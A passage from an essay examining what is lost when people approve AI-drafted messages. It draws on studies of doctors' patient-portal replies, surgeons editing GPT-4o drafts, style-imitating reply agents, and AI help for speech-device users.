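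They can do this because they have information the model lacks. In one of Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples, a patient had elbow pain, and the draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked to examine the patient first.

In another example, the doctor rewrote much of the medical content but kept the draft's pleasantries, including a hope that the patient had enjoyed the Fourth of July weekend. Much of the message's warmth therefore came from the model, although the judgement was the doctor's. Friendly phrases are the easiest part of a draft to approve because they contain nothing to correct. The hospital added a line saying that software had generated part of the message, but didn't specify which part. Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed 15 family doctors in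 the United States and the Netherlands for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, and the doctors' concerns included authenticity and the relationship with the patient.

### Checking takes as long as writing

Drafts save doctors little time. At UC San Diego, they were associated with 22% more reading time, replies that were 18% longer, and no reliable change in writing time. The Dutch clinicians took a median of 153 seconds when they kept much of the draft and 157 when they wrote from scratch. In the New York research, replies from drafts were about 7% faster, but the researchers estimated that reviewing a draft more than doubled reading time.

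Newer results are similar. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a study that found no drop in after-hours work. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which suggests that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that corrections to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling corrections were so common that they took the most time overall.

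If a proper check takes as long as writing, the only way to save much time is to check less. An experiment by Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, shows this clearly. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes with a GPT-4o draft already in the text box. Typing an answer took 52 seconds on average. Answers that began as drafts took 28 seconds, but the ones that surgeons edited took 50. The average for unedited drafts must therefore have been about

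(27.9 − 0.236 × 50.2) ÷ 0.764 ≈ 21 seconds

That is long enough to read the question and some 60 words of answer, with little time left to think about either.

The surgeons edited 23.6% of the drafts, almost the same rate as the British writers. In both experiments the AI's text was already in place, whereas clinicians using the hospital systems have to choose it. That may explain part of the difference in how much people discard, though the surgeons also weren't answering their own patients.

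One surgeon would have advised waiting two weeks before washing one's hair, but he left in the suggested advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

Yet the patients might have been better off with the drafts. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the typed answers as less accurate and less complete than the ones based on drafts. They judged 14 of the typed answers harmful, compared with seven of those that began as editable drafts. The typed answers were also only about 90 characters long. One surgeon pointed out that a hospital would want everyone to give the same date for a follow-up visit. For medical facts, it matters more that an answer is correct than that the doctor would have written it, but this isn't true of an apology.

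### The errors that approval misses

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) distinguishes two problems: drafts that are unreliable because clinicians must edit them heavily, and the "irresponsibility" of sending poor drafts unedited. The second can be serious. Hu and colleagues describe a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

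Expertise helps people catch errors, but experts still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Checking a letter is different from rating a scan, but a fluent letter shows just as little sign that something is wrong.

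Omissions may be especially easy to miss. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automatic error checker on 1,570 drafts from Stanford's hospitals, of which clinicians had used 132. The used drafts contained fewer errors overall, but some subtle omissions were more common in them. This evidence is rough, since the checker's labels fully matched a doctor's for only half of a sample of 100 messages. Still, it is what one would expect if people approve drafts by looking for faults in the text on the screen, where an omission doesn't appear. The parent who approves the calm rewrite may likewise not notice that the word "again" is missing.

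People may also check less as they use these tools more. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (October 2026), clinicians said they verified an average of 70% of what AI drafted for medical records. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, while those who had seen more errors verified more. The survey can't show whether the rest went unchecked because clinicians were complacent or because experienced users knew which passages to skim.

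### Replies that nobody reads first

People who set up automatic replies agree in advance to let a system answer for them, without even a quick check of each message. This is also true of out-of-office replies, but the person who sets one up knows exactly what it will say. An AI agent writes new text each time, so its user agrees to send messages without having seen them.

Developers hope to make this acceptable by having agents write as a particular person would. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, tested one method on 20 people from one organisation. A language model searched each person's meeting transcripts and group chats for evidence of habits such as talkativeness, then used that evidence to fill in a standard questionnaire about communication style for them. The system used the completed questionnaire and some quoted excerpts to generate replies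 to ten imaginary situations at work.

Overall, participants preferred the profile-based replies to generic ones and to replies based on their own questionnaire answers, though preferences varied a lot between people and situations. The excerpts may partly explain this preference, because only the profile-based replies drew on them. The model also rated people too highly on socially desirable traits. An agent built this way would probably make its user sound slightly nicer than they are, much as the British writers seemed friendlier when they wrote with AI.

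Participants could see the conversation behind each rating in their profile, which helped them spot mistakes and sometimes made them revise their view of themselves. They also had to consider which version of themselves an agent should represent at work. This required judgement about their general manner, but not about what to say in any one message.

Even perfect imitation wouldn't answer the first step of the argument. A person's past messages can show what they would probably say, but the parent hasn't yet decided about Friday, so there is no decision to predict. If the parent has threatened to cancel five times before, an agent that imitates them faithfully might well threaten again on the evening when they would have chosen to stop threatening.

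The problem is easier to see in online dating, where Hancock and colleagues expected such agents to appear. Suppose two people each let an agent chat for them in their own style. The agents' chat goes well, and they arrange a dinner. The conversation was supposed to help the two people find out whether they liked each other, but neither has said anything to the other yet. An agent that only arranged the time and place would leave that conversation to them.

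### Messages with little to decide

Much communication is logistical, such as arranging a time and place. Someone who lets AI confirm an appointment or acknowledge an invoice gives up no decision they would want to make themselves, and has more time for messages that need thought. Managers have long signed letters that secretaries drafted, and few people think less of the letters for it. A good secretary also checks with the manager when, for instance, a letter would commit them to something new. An AI agent could similarly send routine confirmations itself but ask the person before sending anything that makes a promise, refuses a request or apologises.

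Greeting cards are a harder case for the argument. People often choose a card by rejecting the verses that embarrass them, which is the kind of approval the second step describes. Yet this seems harmless, because the recipient knows that someone else wrote the verse, and the sender expresses affection by choosing and sending the card. Approval does more harm when the recipient takes the words as the sender's own account of what they feel or intend.

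People writing in a second language can gain from approving a draft. The father who is angry about the late pickup but isn't ending the arrangement has already decided what to say, so he can check whether the draft matches, and the second step of the argument doesn't apply to him. The draft's fluent English may also keep the school from underestimating him. But he needs to understand the draft well enough to judge it, and readers may expect him to be more fluent than he is when they meet.

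### Speech devices and the price of control

Without AI help, people who speak through a device may end up saying nothing. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that these users produce 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for other speakers. A ten-word joke takes them 33 to 50 seconds instead of three to five, and by then the conversation has usually moved on.

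Weinberg, who lost his speech at 15, types on a phone. He is fast, but often finds "the joke window is long gone by the time I am done typing". He stopped using a synthetic voice because it was monotone and had the wrong accent for his region. He now shows people the text so they can imagine the tone. He gave up an audible voice to control how he came across, which suggests that people who depend on devices to communicate don't value speed above everything else.

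The researchers interviewed seven device users, then had five try four AI interfaces for making quick, funny remarks. The interfaces differed in how much they left to the user. The five were willing to give up some control when a remark had to come at the right moment, although earlier research had found device users reluctant to hand decisions to AI.

That choice is easy to defend. The argument about approval compares the message someone sends with the one they would have written, but in a fast conversation a device user might not have managed to say anything. A joke that is only partly theirs may express more of them than silence does. Still, the researchers found that AI suggestions could influence what users intended to say, and they cite work by Valencia and others in which device users worried that AI text would make them seem incapable of communicating or unwilling to make the effort.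 The groups were very small, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply to device users in general. People may also want more control over a conversation with a doctor than over a joke.

### Losing the ability to write

It is plausible that people who mostly approve drafts become worse at writing without them, but the evidence is thin. *Editing with AI* raises the possibility that doctors who rely on drafts will lose some of their clinical judgement, and one surgeon said that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking". But nobody tested the surgeons' judgement afterwards. The mammogram experiment has the same limit, since it measured people's performance only while they were looking at bad advice.

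Practice with AI might even help. Many HAILEY users came away more confident, although confidence isn't skill.

A proper test would measure how well people write unaided, randomly assign some of them to several months of AI drafts, and then measure their unaided writing again. Most experiments on messages have lasted a single session. A writing test would also miss some effects. For example, the parent who approves calm rewrites for a year might keep their grammar and vocabulary but get less practice at working out what they want from the other parent and asking for it.
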